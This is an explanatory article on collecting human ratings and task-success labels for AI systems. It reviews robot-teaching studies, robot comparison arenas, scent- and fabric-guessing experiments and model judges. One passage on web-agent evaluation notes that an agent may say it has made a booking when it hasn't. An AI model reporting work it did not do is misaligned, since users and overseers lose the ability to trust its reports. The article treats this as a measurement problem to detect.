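# Human Ratings of AI Responses and Task Success: How They Are Collected, How Reliable They Are, and How Model Judges Compare

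## What are human judges asked to decide, and what can their answers correct?

Human feedback on an AI system is a person's judgement of something the system produced. Developers collect it to measure a system or to change it. The person may click a thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, mark a robot's attempt at a chore as a failure, or score how closely a machine's guess about a fabric matches how the fabric feels. This person is a human judge, whether they are a user, a paid annotator or an expert. Developers now often use a second AI model as the judge instead, and whether this works depends a good deal on what the person was deciding.

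In an invented example, a person types an instruction for a robot arm to put the apple on the plate, but the robot picks up a ball. The person marks that response bad and explains that the apple is beside the cup. On its next attempt, the robot puts the apple on the plate. The person marks this response good, then marks the whole session a success.

### One response and the whole task

The good and bad marks are response ratings, verdicts on a single output. The mark at the end is a task-success judgement, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the robot accomplished the whole task. The two can easily differ: if the person had asked the robot only to grip the apple for now, a clean grip would deserve a good rating while the plate was still empty. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), where 35 non-experts taught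 robots by chat, a response counted as good if it followed the latest piece of feedback, whether or not the task was finished.

A rating under that rule measures how well the robot follows instructions. A robot could get several good ratings without ever putting the apple on the plate, so the average rating is not a success rate. The success mark records only whether the robot completed the task, not that it first went for the ball.

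### Yes or no, a number, a choice, a correction

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A rating assigns an attempt ξ a number from some range [a, b], and a yes-or-no verdict is a rating with only two possible values. In a comparison, the person picks either ξ₁ or ξ₂. In a correction, the person chooses a change Δξ so that ξ + Δξ is the attempt they wanted instead, so there are as many options as there are possible attempts.

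If a judge rates the robot's attempt with the ball only as "bad", the rating does not show whether the robot chose the wrong object, misheard the instruction or gripped clumsily. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in *UXBench*, a study of like and dislike clicks on a Chinese AI assistant. Their labels do not explain why a user is satisfied or not, but they justify the yes-or-no form on the grounds that it matches the buttons people press.

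A numerical scale adds degree, so a nearly correct response can score above a badly wrong one. But some people rate more strictly than others. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers rate 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities, each from 1 to 5. For 17 of the 18 qualities, consistent differences in strictness between workers far outweighed the differences between conversations. The workers showed some agreement about which conversations were better only after a statistical correction for strictness. A middle option can also lower accuracy, as it did when Hong and colleagues let AI models answer "neutral" while predicting users' clicks. Many models gave that answer for bad responses that were difficult to judge.

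Comparing responses reduces the problem of judges differing in strictness, since a harsh judge and a lenient one can still prefer the same response. It also separates responses that would get the same score on a coarse scale. In a check by Hong and colleagues on 30 pairs of responses, scoring each response separately from 1 to 4 left 60% of the pairs tied. But a comparison doesn't show whether either response is good enough. If the task is to move an apple, and one robot grabs a ball while another drops the ball on the floor, a judge who must choose will pick one even though both failed. Users also normally see one response at a time, so someone usually has to set up the comparison.

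Answers in words carry the most information. For example, "The apple is the one beside the cup" rules out the ball and identifies the right object. *TouchAI* (Zhong, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes a textile experiment in which only such descriptions move the system from one guess to the next. A participant feels two fabrics inside a box and describes how the target differs from a reference fabric the system already knows. The system converts the description into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), adds it to the reference fabric's vector, and guesses whichever of 20 fabrics is closest to the result. After a wrong guess, the guessed fabric becomes the new reference and the participant describes the difference again.

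Feedback in words is hard to count, and somebody has to interpret it. Making detailed corrections may also give people a more negative view of the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, showed 107 people the output of a supposed face detector that was right 80% of the time throughout. Some participants only marked each result right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew boxes took a more negative view of how the detector had changed over the session. The abstract also reports lower trust and lower perceived accuracy, but neither difference between the two groups was statistically significant in this experiment.

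### What the user, the annotator and the expert can know

The user set the goal, so they know things about it that were never recorded. For example, one typical query in a standard test collection is "hubble telescope achievements". The searcher wanted scientific achievements, and a page solely about the telescope's faults and repairs did not count. An annotator who sees only those three words and a web page has to guess that. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) use "gold" only for labels from the person who needed the information, and treat departures from those labels as errors.

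Adding annotators will not necessarily make ratings more accurate. Suppose each annotator's score is the user's own score, plus a misreading that all the annotators share, plus some personal noise. Averaging more scores reduces the noise but leaves the shared misreading unchanged. Thomas and colleagues give the example of people who type a company's name into a search engine because they want to reach its website. If the annotators do not realise this, they will not give the search engine credit for returning the site, however many annotators there are.

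Users may lack the knowledge to notice a mistake, since a wrong answer about a medicine can read just as pleasantly as a right one. They also seldom give a verdict. Across 40,000 sampled sessions, Hong and colleagues counted 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16%, and 10,337 cases of a user repeating a question. Repetition is a far more common signal, but developers have to infer what such behaviour means, since even sharing a response can be praise or the start of a complaint.

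The annotator works from a record, such as a transcript or a set of screenshots. For a system that acts over many steps, the full record of its actions and what it saw is called a trajectory. Records preserve some qualities better than others. The pooled ratings that Müller and colleagues collected showed moderate stability for accuracy and satisfaction, but poor stability for rapport and for how human the recommender seemed. Many of the 18 qualities also blurred into a single overall impression. The study compared annotators with one another and not with the people who had held the conversations, so five annotators could agree that a user was satisfied and all be wrong. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which the emotions annotators perceived often did not match what users felt, so it relies on users' reports of their own emotions.

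The record that raters see can sometimes be improved. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites on a person's behalf, two annotators rated results on 22 tasks using the user's dialogue, the agent's final answer, and the titles and addresses of the open tabs. For tasks that involved changing something on a site, the protocol also called for a second rating based on the saved changes, because an agent may say it has made a booking when it hasn't. Even so, an AI judge that played the user separated successes from failures better than the outside raters did, and its advantage was that it had the full statement of the user's need.

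An expert can catch errors in answers that users like, such as a wrong dose or a program that runs today but corrupts a file tomorrow. But expertise doesn't reveal what a particular user wanted, and an expert who reads only the telescope query can't tell any better than anyone else. In the test collection that contains that query, trained assessors avoided this problem by inventing their own search topics and then labeling the documents, so each assessor was both expert and user. Search companies more often put expert knowledge into instructions for annotators, and Google's are more than 170 pages long.

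### When there is a right answer, and when the opinion is the answer

When the instruction is to put an apple on a plate, the correct result is fixed in advance. Anyone who can see the table can check it, and a judge whose answer doesn't match what is there is mistaken. The correct result of "move it a bit to the left" depends on who is asking, and Liang and colleagues use a nearly identical request as an example of this. You can't settle how far "a bit" is by measuring the table, so two users can give opposite verdicts on the same movement without either being wrong, and an annotator can be wrong only about what the user thinks.

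The meaning of a judge's score depends on whether the judge was asked about a fixed target or for an opinion. To score a judge, researchers need a reference label, the verdict they treat as correct. This label represents a fact when the target is fixed, but for an opinion it represents somebody's view, and the first thing to ask is whose view it is.

Zhong and colleagues define perceptual alignment as agreement between an AI system's assessments and people's subjective judgements about the physical world, through any of the senses. In their touch experiment, the experimenters know which fabric the participant is holding, so they can check whether a guess is correct. Success alone would not distinguish a wrong guess that felt almost identical to the target from one that felt nothing like it. After each wrong guess, they therefore asked the participant to score from 1 to 10 how well the guess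 fitted the participant's description and how similar the guessed fabric felt to the target. The experimenters have no correct answer against which to check these scores.

Many tasks mix fact and opinion. In later experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues had a program sort textbook passages into history and computer science and list the five words that mattered most to its choice. The subject of a passage was a fact, but the word list was partly opinion. "Compiler" clearly points to computer science, but nobody can prove which word belongs in fifth place. The program's accuracy again stayed at 80%, yet participants thought it improved from the first round to the last, whereas participants in the face experiment had thought the detector got worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the element of opinion explains the difference, but this remains a hypothesis, and the experiments also differed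 in material and length. Only 4 of the 111 people who signed up for the face experiment failed a check on whether they could tell correct results from errors. People judged single results well but still misjudged the trend, which is a reason to count individual verdicts instead of asking for a general impression at the end.

The data still contain opinion when the target is fixed. In the robot lessons, the success label recorded whether the user believed the robot had done the task, which will usually, though not always, match whether it had.

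### Measuring a system and changing it

The word "bad" and the explanation after it changed what the robot arm did next without changing the model that controls the arm. The explanation stayed in the conversation, which the model takes as input, so the correction lasts only as long as the explanation fits within the model's input limit. A lasting change requires training, in which developers use stored examples to adjust the model's internal numbers.

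Developers may also use a verdict only for measurement. Liang and colleagues used the response ratings only to track how responsive their models were, and used the success labels to select sessions for training. Hong and colleagues used likes and dislikes for both training and measurement. They trained a judge on about 17,100 of them from May 2026 and tested it on 2,000 others from January to March, so that no test case could leak into the training.

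Rating errors do more harm in training than in measurement. A wrong verdict in a measurement shifts a number, and many such errors cancel out if they are random, but a system trained on consistent errors learns to repeat them. Labellers who never reward the company website will help to build a search engine with the same fault, a risk Thomas and colleagues warn of for low-quality labels in general.

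### Why developers turned to model judges

A model judge is a language model or vision-language model that gives the verdict a human judge would otherwise give. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Using a model as a judge is also called LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for "large language model".

The appeal of automated feedback is mostly practical, because human feedback takes time and money to collect. In the robot lessons, a typical turn took 56 seconds, most of it spent watching the robot move, and 35 people doing ten sessions each produced 350 sessions a day. Rating ten film conversations took a crowd worker about 23 minutes and cost £3.75, and each conversation needed several workers. Studies with live users cost even more and are hard to scale up, which Müller and colleagues give as the reason researchers turned to outside annotators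 and language models. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) also cites cost and scale as reasons to use automated feedback in training, but warns that it may be harder to interpret and less faithful to what people want.

From their experience with the search engine Bing, Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft rate model labelling above crowd work on cost, time, reliability and the ability to scale. They report that it matched real searchers better than any group of human labellers they studied. They still relied on a small set of careful labels from real searchers to choose the model and its instructions, and found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of those instructions could shift the results unpredictably. A model judge also usually reads the same kind of record as a human annotator, and can misjudge the user for the same reasons. Müller and colleagues recommend treating a model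 judge as a single rater, whose verdicts need pooling and checking like any other rater's.

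## How are response ratings and task-success labels collected in the same session?

Google DeepMind's robot lessons, which Liang and colleagues published in 2024, are still the clearest case of people rating responses and labeling task success in the same session. The language model they taught, PaLM 2-S, is long out of date, but their method of collecting labels is still current. Their published numbers are detailed enough for readers to see what each label measured.

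### A lesson, turn by turn

Each user had a chat window beside a simulated robot. At the start of a session, software picked one of 78 tasks at random. The tasks covered five types of robot: a robot dog, an arm on a mobile base, a pair of arms with grippers, a pair of larger arms without hands, and an arm with a three-fingered hand. The tasks ranged from simple ones, such as sitting down and giving a high five, to fiddly ones, such as inserting a plug.

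The user typed an instruction, and the model replied with 10 to 15 lines of code that described a goal, such as a small distance between the hand and the apple. A separate controller then computed the movements. The user watched the robot, could mark the response good or bad, and typed a correction if needed. The session counted as a success when the user clicked a success button, and as a failure if the robot had not completed the task within seven rounds of input. Successful sessions averaged two to three turns and failed ones five to six, so some users gave up before the limit.

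The 35 non-experts had all practised with the robots in pilot sessions. Once there were several models to compare, the software also chose the model at random and did not tell the user which it was. One trained model originally took about seven seconds to reply, while another took one. Liang and colleagues compressed the slow model because the wait annoyed users. This also removed an obvious clue to its identity.

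### Why the two rates differ

A good rating meant only that the robot had followed the latest piece of feedback, so a failed session could still contain several good ratings. Users often split a task into steps. For example, if the robot grips an apple, lifts it and holds it over a plate as asked, but then fails four times to let go, the session has three good ratings out of seven and counts as a failure.

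In the lesson with the ball and the apple, by contrast, the user rated the responses [bad, good] and marked the session a success, so 50% of the responses were good and 100% of the tasks succeeded. Liang and colleagues leave the first turn of every session out of their good-rating rate, because the user hasn't yet corrected the robot. Under that definition the same session scores 100%, and a session that succeeds on the first turn doesn't count towards the rate.

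With the original model, the good-rating rate and the success rate had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean that they rise together in a straight line. Liang and colleagues do not say what each data point represents. Since the correlation is between rates, each point is presumably a group of sessions, which could be all the sessions of one user or all those on one task. Their appendix contains related plots of both kinds.

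If each point is a task, the correlation may only mean that easy tasks get more good ratings and more successes. If each point is a user, some of the correlation may come from lenient users, who click both "good" and "success" more readily. Part of the correlation also follows from how the labels are collected. A user who declares success has normally just seen a response they liked, so nearly every success that took more than one turn adds a good rating, while a typical failure adds four or five turns with mostly bad ratings. Liang and colleagues present the 0.92 correlation as a sign that the data met expectations, and it is adequate evidence for that. It doesn't show that early good ratings predict success later in the same session, or that a robot trained to earn good ratings would finish more tasks.

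### How a success label became a correction

Liang and colleagues write a session as a sequence:

[P, h₀, c₀, h₁, c₁, …, h_T, c_T, r]

P describes the robot and the commands it accepts. Each h is a message from the user, each c is the code the model wrote in reply, and r is the success label. In an earlier version of the paper, Liang and colleagues define r as a reward of 1 if the user declares success and 0 if the session runs out of turns.

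The model trained only on successful sessions. The first round of data collection produced 299 of these, and a larger model reworded each user message in five ways to add more training data. Given the start of a session, the model learned to predict the rest, including what the user would type next. Training did not use the good and bad ratings, so in the apple lesson the model would train on the code that fetched the ball as well as the code that fetched the apple.

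When a new user types a message, the trained model generates eight possible continuations of the session, writing both sides of the conversation. Any continuation that reaches an ending counts as a success, because the model was trained only on successful endings. The system picks the successful continuation with the fewest turns, or a random one if none reaches an ending, and runs only its first piece of code. After the user replies, the system samples eight more. The method is called Language Model Predictive Control, after model predictive control, the engineering term for this kind of repeated planning.

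Suppose in one continuation the robot grabs the ball, gets a correction and then fetches the apple, while in another it goes straight for the apple. The second is shorter, so its code runs. The choice between the two responses therefore comes from a label on the whole session, although no user compared them.

Liang and colleagues also tried training on failed sessions, with the model predicting whether each continuation would fail and discarding those that would. Success on unseen tasks was 14 points lower than without the failed sessions. They suspect that too many of the eight samples were wasted on failures. Other training methods do learn from sessions labeled as failures.

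### What improved

The model never trained on 27 of the 78 tasks. On these tasks, users marked 39.4% of sessions as successes with the original model and 66.3% with the trained one. The average number of turns in a successful session fell from 2.4 to 1.9.

Liang and colleagues also tested two alternatives. One added five similar examples from past successful sessions to the original model's input, without any training. The other trained the model to go directly to the code that had finally worked, without showing it the corrections in between. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, shows the share of sessions not completed by the first response that still ended in success.

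| Model, on unseen tasks | Success | Success on first turn | Good-rating rate | Success after a first miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4% | 17.5% | 18.1% | 27% |
| Original with retrieved examples | 51.9% | 27.9% | 20.9% | 33% |
| Trained to skip to the final code | 59.4% | 41.7% | 24.7% | 31% |
| Trained on whole sessions | 66.3% | 34.8% | 26.5% | 48% |

The rise in the good-rating rate from 18.1% to 26.5% is not clear evidence that the robot responded better to corrections. Failed sessions are long and full of bad ratings, so having fewer of them would raise the rate by itself. If the last response in every successful session was rated good, and failed sessions averaged five and a half turns with both models, those last responses alone would make up about 7% of the counted turns before training and about 15% after it. That eight-point gain would account for nearly all of the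 rise.

The last column is better evidence. After a first miss, users of the original model succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 48% for users of the model trained on whole sessions. The model trained to skip to the final code succeeded most often on the first try, but it was barely better than the original at recovering from a mistake. So the corrections in the middle of a session seem to have taught the whole-session model something that the final code alone did not. Liang and colleagues suggest using the model trained to skip ahead for the first instruction and the whole-session model afterwards.

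A second round of training, which added sessions collected with the improved models, did not raise success rates further. For the model trained on whole sessions, success fell by 1.9 points on unseen tasks and by 5.5 points on the training tasks. Changes this small may be noise, because the typical task had only four sessions per model. Liang and colleagues think the new sessions were too similar to the old ones. That would make sense, because training on selected successes mostly teaches a model to do more often what it could already do sometimes.

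### Nobody checked the success button

The success labels were self-reported. Liang and colleagues removed less than 4% of the data as invalid or incorrect, but they don't mention a second person or a program checking the labels. A program could have checked at least some of them. For example, one task was to bring a red cube 20 cm to the left of a green goal, and the simulator already tracked both positions.

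The 66.3% is therefore the share of sessions in which a user was satisfied that the robot had done the task. If the users were lenient, the true success rate is lower. The difference between user satisfaction and actual success hardly matters for a request like "move a bit to the left", but matters a lot for the red cube.

The comparison between models is more reliable than either percentage. Users got models at random and didn't know which one they had, so strict and lenient users should have been spread fairly evenly between the models. Practice doesn't explain the improvement either, because the average user's success rate with the original model changed by only 0.6 points between the first and second halves of the experiments. However, blinding can't rule out that training on sessions users approved made the movements look more convincing without making them more correct. The paper contains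 nothing to suggest this happened, but it also has no measurement that would detect it.

In nearly all of the sessions, users watched a simulated robot. The team also ran eight tasks on real hardware, four or five times each, and the trained model averaged 75% success against 53.8% for the original. Some tasks went much worse than in simulation. The mobile arm knocked over a drinks can every time in simulation but only once in five real attempts, because the real arm moved too slowly. A "success" label from the simulated version of that task would usually have been wrong for the real robot.

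### The "top users"

Liang and colleagues also scored each of the 35 users by success rate, with more credit for tasks that other users tended to fail, and picked 10 as top users. During training, they replaced these users' names with the label "top-user". At run time, they put that label on every session, whoever was typing, so that the model would respond as it would to a top user.

The method worked surprisingly well given that the top users had contributed only about a tenth of the training data and had covered 11 of the training tasks. Success on unseen tasks was 10.5 points lower without the label. It was 21.7 points lower when the model was trained only on the top users' sessions, so the model needed the other users' data too. Both figures come from only two of the five robots.

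The score relies on each user's own success labels. A user could reach the top by teaching well, but also by drawing lucky tasks or clicking "success" too easily. Users did differ in how they judged. When Liang and colleagues mapped the feedback, they found clusters in which the other users seemed more pessimistic and gave bad ratings even in sessions that later succeeded.

Still, generous rating alone can't easily explain the result, because imitating the top users' sessions led everyone else to declare success more often, even though they did not know which model they had. It is less clear what the top users did differently. A language model classified their messages as kinder and less likely to give exact numbers, a finding Liang and colleagues call preliminary. Many top users said they started with short, simple instructions and added detail only when the robot got something wrong.

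### Comparing real robots, from 2025

More recent studies have people compare robots instead of teaching them. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) recruited evaluators at seven academic institutions that all had the same type of robot arm. They tested seven policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

When an evaluator requests two policies, a central server picks them at random and hides their names. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction and runs the first policy until it finishes or runs out of time. After restoring the scene as closely as possible, the evaluator runs the second. The evaluator then gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, says which policy did better and writes down why. Atreya and colleagues call this double-blind evaluation.

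The progress score is roughly a success label with partial credit, and the preference captures differences that the score misses. The two did not match in 11% of comparisons. In some of these, the evaluator clearly preferred one robot even though the scores were tied, and in others the evaluator preferred the robot with the lower score. One evaluator gave both robots full marks for taking an object out of a bowl, but preferred the one that set it down on the table next to the bowl, as a person would. Another preferred a robot that moved a computer mouse on the first attempt over one that dropped it and had to pick it up again.

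Researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model to turn comparisons into a ranking. It gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that A beats B at σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This ignores the task, which is a problem when evaluators can choose any task. If both policies are very bad at folding towels, a preference between them on that task is little evidence of their general ability. Atreya and colleagues added terms for how hard a task is and how well it suits a particular policy, and estimated these from the preferences as well. Their model gives A a higher probability of beating B when A is likely to solve the task and B is not.

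Atreya and colleagues then checked the ranking from comparisons against a much more laborious one, based on each policy's average progress. To produce it, the evaluators ran the other five policies on the same task after each of the 612 comparisons, bringing the total to 4,284 attempts. The ranking from comparisons was closer to this laborious ranking than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks was. The check somewhat favors RoboArena, because the laborious ranking used the same tasks and evaluators as the comparisons, while the conventional test used different tasks.

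This design fixes several weaknesses of the robot lessons. The evaluators watch real robots, so success in simulation can't mislead them. Both policies in a pair get the same task, starting position and judge, so neither benefits from an easier task or a more lenient judge. Nobody teaches the robot, so teaching skill doesn't affect the results, but the study also can't measure how well a robot takes correction. Spreading the work over several institutions makes it harder for any one of them to bias the results, which matters because evaluators earn the right to have their own policies tested by testing other people's.

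One person still judges each comparison, and Atreya and colleagues do not report how often two evaluators would agree about the same attempt. Evaluators may recognize some policies even with the names hidden. One of the seven often didn't move, and an experienced evaluator could probably guess which one it was. Atreya and colleagues also haven't tested what would happen if some evaluators answered at random or dishonestly.

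Collection has continued since the paper. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 sessions and 10,783 robot attempts as of July 2026.

### Paid operators and a separate success label

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to more places and kinds of robot. Over 41 days in September and October 2026, the researchers collected 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. They argue that efforts relying on students and volunteers are hard to sustain, so they hired up to 30 full-time operators. The operators compared five specialised robot policies and three general-purpose AI models, again without knowing which was which. They could declare a tie, and they also recorded progress, wrote feedback and rated difficulty from 1 to 10.

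The main ranking in this study uses the success or failure of each attempt, not the operator's preference. It models the probability that policy p succeeds at task t as σ(θ_p − β_t), where θ_p is the policy's ability and β_t is the task's difficulty. When both robots fail, the ranking doesn't require a winner, and the failures count as evidence that the task is hard. Two successes count as evidence that it is easy.

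The operators' difficulty ratings serve as a starting estimate for β_t. Success fell from 30.7% on tasks the operators rated 1 to 4 to 0.4% on tasks they rated 9 or 10. Some of that drop could arise because the operators recorded difficulty along with their other verdicts, and someone who has just watched two robots fail may well call the task harder than they would have beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the mix of tasks and robots may explain part of the drop.

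In a separate set of trials, the operators used a fixed list of criteria for each task. These trials show how much a yes-or-no label can leave out. When the task was to close a laptop, one policy got the lid at least nearly shut in 24 of 25 trials but completed the task in only seven. Success labels would count the other 18 trials as failures, without distinguishing the 17 near misses from attempts in which the robot never touched the laptop. On a humanoid robot, no policy completed any of the five tasks, but the policies' average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

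Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether different sites would rank the systems the same way. They repeatedly split the sites into two halves at random, ranked the systems separately in each half, and counted how many pairs of systems came out in the same order. About 85% of pairs did for two of the robots, compared with 59% for the third, a low-cost arm called the SO-101. Chance alone would give 50%. The two halves differed in their tasks and surroundings as well as their operators, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the disagreement came from the people judging.

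## Can ratings show whether a machine perceives what a person perceives?

Observers can see whether a robot has shut a laptop, but they can't check how a scent smells to another person. Researchers comparing how a machine represents a smell with how a person perceives it therefore have to rely on what the person reports. Two studies from University College London made this kind of comparison through a guessing game. In *Sniff AI*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used scents, and in *TouchAI*, Zhong and colleagues used hidden fabrics. *TouchAI* appeared in February 2026, but its sessions took place in early 2024, so both studies describe models of about the same age.

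### How the guessing game works

In Sniff AI, a device released one of 20 natural scents for ten seconds, and each of the 40 participants described it aloud without naming it. Speech recognition turned the description into text. An embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, then turned the text into a vector q of 3,072 numbers. The researchers had already stored 20 vectors, each made from a short catalogue text about one scent. The system guessed the scent whose vector vᵢ had the highest cosine similarity with the description:

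cos(q, vᵢ) = (q · vᵢ) / (‖q‖ ‖vᵢ‖)

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, not on their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After a wrong guess, the participant described the scent again, and the system had three guesses in all.

The second task used the same comparison method as TouchAI, with a known reference scent and a hidden target. The system added the vector of the participant's comparison to the vector of the reference, then rescaled the sum to length 1:

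q = (v_ref + v_diff) / ‖v_ref + v_diff‖

As an invented example, suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for minty and one for woody. Peppermint is (1, 0), cedarwood is (0, 1) and eucalyptus is (0.8, 0.6). If the reference is peppermint and the description "woodier" becomes (0, 1), adding the two gives (1, 1). The cosine similarity of this sum is 0.99 with eucalyptus and 0.71 with each of the other two scents, so the system guesses eucalyptus. The device then releases eucalyptus, which becomes the next reference if the guess is wrong. The system gets up to five guesses.

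TouchAI used only the comparison task, with a smaller embedding model, and gave the description twice the weight of the starting vector. From the second round on, it added each new description to its previous query, so earlier descriptions kept some influence.

Neither system smells or touches anything. In Sniff AI, the catalogue text for rosemary gives only the oil's name, the plant's Latin name and a chemical registry number. It doesn't describe the smell. To match rosemary to a description of something green that goes in a stew, the embedding model must have learned the connection from other text. The TouchAI texts do describe how fabrics feel, for example that denim is coarse and thick. Both games therefore test whether a model can connect people's words for a sensation with its cause, which is a narrower ability than perceiving the sensation.

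### What random guessing would achieve

TouchAI's 40 participants completed 80 tasks, in which the system made 362 guesses. It found the target in 18 tasks, or 22.5%, while Zhong and colleagues give 23.7% for random guessing. Once the system rules out the reference, 19 fabrics remain, so a random guess misses with probability 18/19. The chance of five misses in a row is (18/19)⁵, or 76.3%, which leaves 23.7% for at least one hit. This assumes that the guesser may repeat a wrong answer. Without repeats, it would succeed 5/19 of the time, or 26.3%.

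The Sniff AI paper gives no chance rates, so those in the table below come from applying the same calculation to its rules. The first task has no reference to rule out, so its rate is 1 − (19/20)³.

| Game | Candidates | Guesses allowed | Successes | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sniff AI, description | 20 | 3 | 22 of 80 (27.5%) | 14.3% |
| Sniff AI, comparison | 19 | 5 | 60 of 160 (37.5%) | 23.7% |
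| TouchAI, comparison | 19 | 5 | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 23.7% |

Both papers describe the alignment they found as limited, but the evidence for it is stronger in the scent study. Random guessing would have produced about 11 successes in the first scent task and 38 in the second, so the actual counts of 22 and 60 are unlikely to be luck. The embedding model captured something about how scents smell. TouchAI's overall success rate of 22.5% provides no such evidence, but 80 tasks are too few to rule out a modest ability, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 15% and 33%.

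TouchAI's success count is also slightly uncertain. Zhong and colleagues report that only 16 of the 18 successes came within five attempts, although five was the limit. Participants rated only wrong guesses, and 346 of the 362 guesses have ratings, which also suggests 16 successes. In that case, the success rate would be 20%.

### Favourite answers

In the scent comparison task, the system guessed peppermint 137 times out of 648, when an even spread would have given each scent about 32 guesses. It guessed cinnamon five times. Peppermint was also the scent it identified correctly most often, in seven of the eight rounds where peppermint was the target, but the other 130 peppermint guesses were wrong. A guess of peppermint was right about one time in twenty, which is no better than chance.

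The method of adding vectors may have contributed. "Less minty" is still a phrase about mint, so its vector may well be close to peppermint's, and adding it would then move the query towards peppermint instead of away from it. Zhong and colleagues report that participants noticed the system often answered peppermint or lemon when they mentioned mint or citrus, even when they were ruling it out.

Favouring one answer can't raise the overall success rate above chance, because every scent was the target equally often. A system that always guessed peppermint would be right only in the peppermint rounds. But favouring an answer can badly distort the results for individual items. TouchAI correctly guessed silk satin in all four tasks where it was the target, which the paper gives as its main example of good alignment. But silk satin was also one of the fabrics that the system tended to guess, so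 four successes out of four are weak evidence of understanding. The system never correctly guessed ten of the 20 fabrics, including denim and faux fur.

### What the ratings measure

In TouchAI, participants rated the similarity of silk satin and a light viscose fabric at 9.6 out of 10, so mistaking one for the other is hardly a failure of perception. Success rates can't show how close a wrong answer was, so both studies also used ratings of validity (fit with the participant's description) and similarity to the target.

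In Sniff AI, participants rated the validity and similarity of wrong guesses from 0 to 10, and the software recorded 10 for both when a guess was correct. Validity averaged 5.30 and similarity 5.33, slightly above the midpoint of 5, and the paper concludes that users found the guesses marginally valid. Without the 60 automatic tens, both averages fall to about 4.8, slightly below the midpoint.

Across the 20 scents, average validity and success rate correlated at 0.64, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign that people's perceptions tracked the system's real effectiveness. Some of that correlation arises because every success automatically received a validity score of ten. In TouchAI, where people rated only the wrong guesses, the corresponding correlation was 0.21 and not statistically significant.

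One participant described geranium, the target, as less spicy, more flowery and closer to nature than pine, though not in a pleasant way. The system guessed cedarwood, which the participant rated 8 for validity and 2 for similarity. Zhong and colleagues count this as a case of alignment because cedarwood matched the description. The participant accepted cedarwood as a fair reading of the description, but the description had not captured what makes geranium smell like geranium. A guess can easily score high on validity when the description is vague, since many scents are "fresh" or "pleasant".

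Such cases were rare with fabrics. Of the 346 wrong guesses that people rated in TouchAI, 4.9% had high validity and low similarity, and 1.2% had the reverse. Both ratings were high for 26% and low for 34%, with the rest near the middle. The two ratings correlated at 0.76. The system may usually have found a similar fabric when it interpreted the words well. Or the two questions may have measured much the same impression, because participants were holding the target while they rated, and a fabric that feels like the target will also tend to fit a description of it.

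The ratings also lack a baseline. TouchAI's wrong guesses averaged 5.27 for validity and 4.77 for similarity on a scale from 1 to 10, but participants did not rate fabrics picked at random, so it is unclear how much higher these scores are than random guesses would receive. Sniff AI comes closer to a baseline because participants also rated how similar the starting reference was to the target. In rounds where the system never found the target, the starting reference averaged 3.68 for similarity and the first guess averaged 4.70, so the first description seems to have moved the system closer to the right smell.

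### Did describing again help?

After that first guess, similarity did not improve. The published success rates in the scent comparison task also fell with each guess. Of 160 first guesses, 19 were correct, or 11.9%. The rates for the second to fifth guesses, among the rounds still going, were 9.9%, 9.4%, 8.7% and 4.8%. The remaining rounds were probably harder, which could hide some benefit from the extra descriptions, but nothing in these results suggests that the system was getting better at identifying the scent.

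Sniff AI's success rate was 27.5% in the first task and 37.5% in the second, which involved comparing scents. Zhong and colleagues found that the increase was not statistically significant. The extra guesses allowed in the second task can account for it, without any benefit from comparing scents. After three guesses, the limit in the first task, the second task had reached 45 successes in 160 rounds, or 28.1%.

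Feedback in these games also could not change the embedding model's representations. It only moved the query among 20 fixed vectors. If the model had put rosemary's vector in the wrong place, a participant could not correct it, even by describing rosemary perfectly.

A round might equally fail because the participant described the target poorly. Many participants found smells hard to put into words, and neither study had another person guess from the same descriptions. If people also found the target only 40% of the time, Sniff AI's 37.5% would be a good result. In TouchAI, participants described faux fur in similar words and the system still never found it, which is some indirect evidence that the descriptions were not to blame.

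### People's consistency as a ceiling

Researchers have tried to make this human comparison for images. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) showed people a small image patch and two altered versions, and asked which version looked closer to the original. Five people judged each test item. A model's score on an item is the share of people who made the same choice, so if four people chose the left patch and one chose the right, a model that chooses left scores 80%.

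If a share p of people choose left, two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For the four-to-one split, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. The average for artificial distortions such as blur and noise is 82.6%, the source of the 83% that researchers often quote as the human ceiling. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) still uses 83% as the ceiling. But agreement depends on the images. It averages 69.5% for the outputs of real image-processing software, such as programs that sharpen or colour pictures, and 73.9% over all six test sets.

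The word "ceiling" is misleading, because a model can score higher. A model that always chose the more popular answer would get 80% on the four-to-one item, where a typical person gets 68%. By the same reasoning, the highest possible score on the distortions is between 82.6% and about 90%, depending on how the disagreements are spread over the items. A model that scored above 83% would predict the majority's answer better than a typical person does, which doesn't require seeing better than people do.

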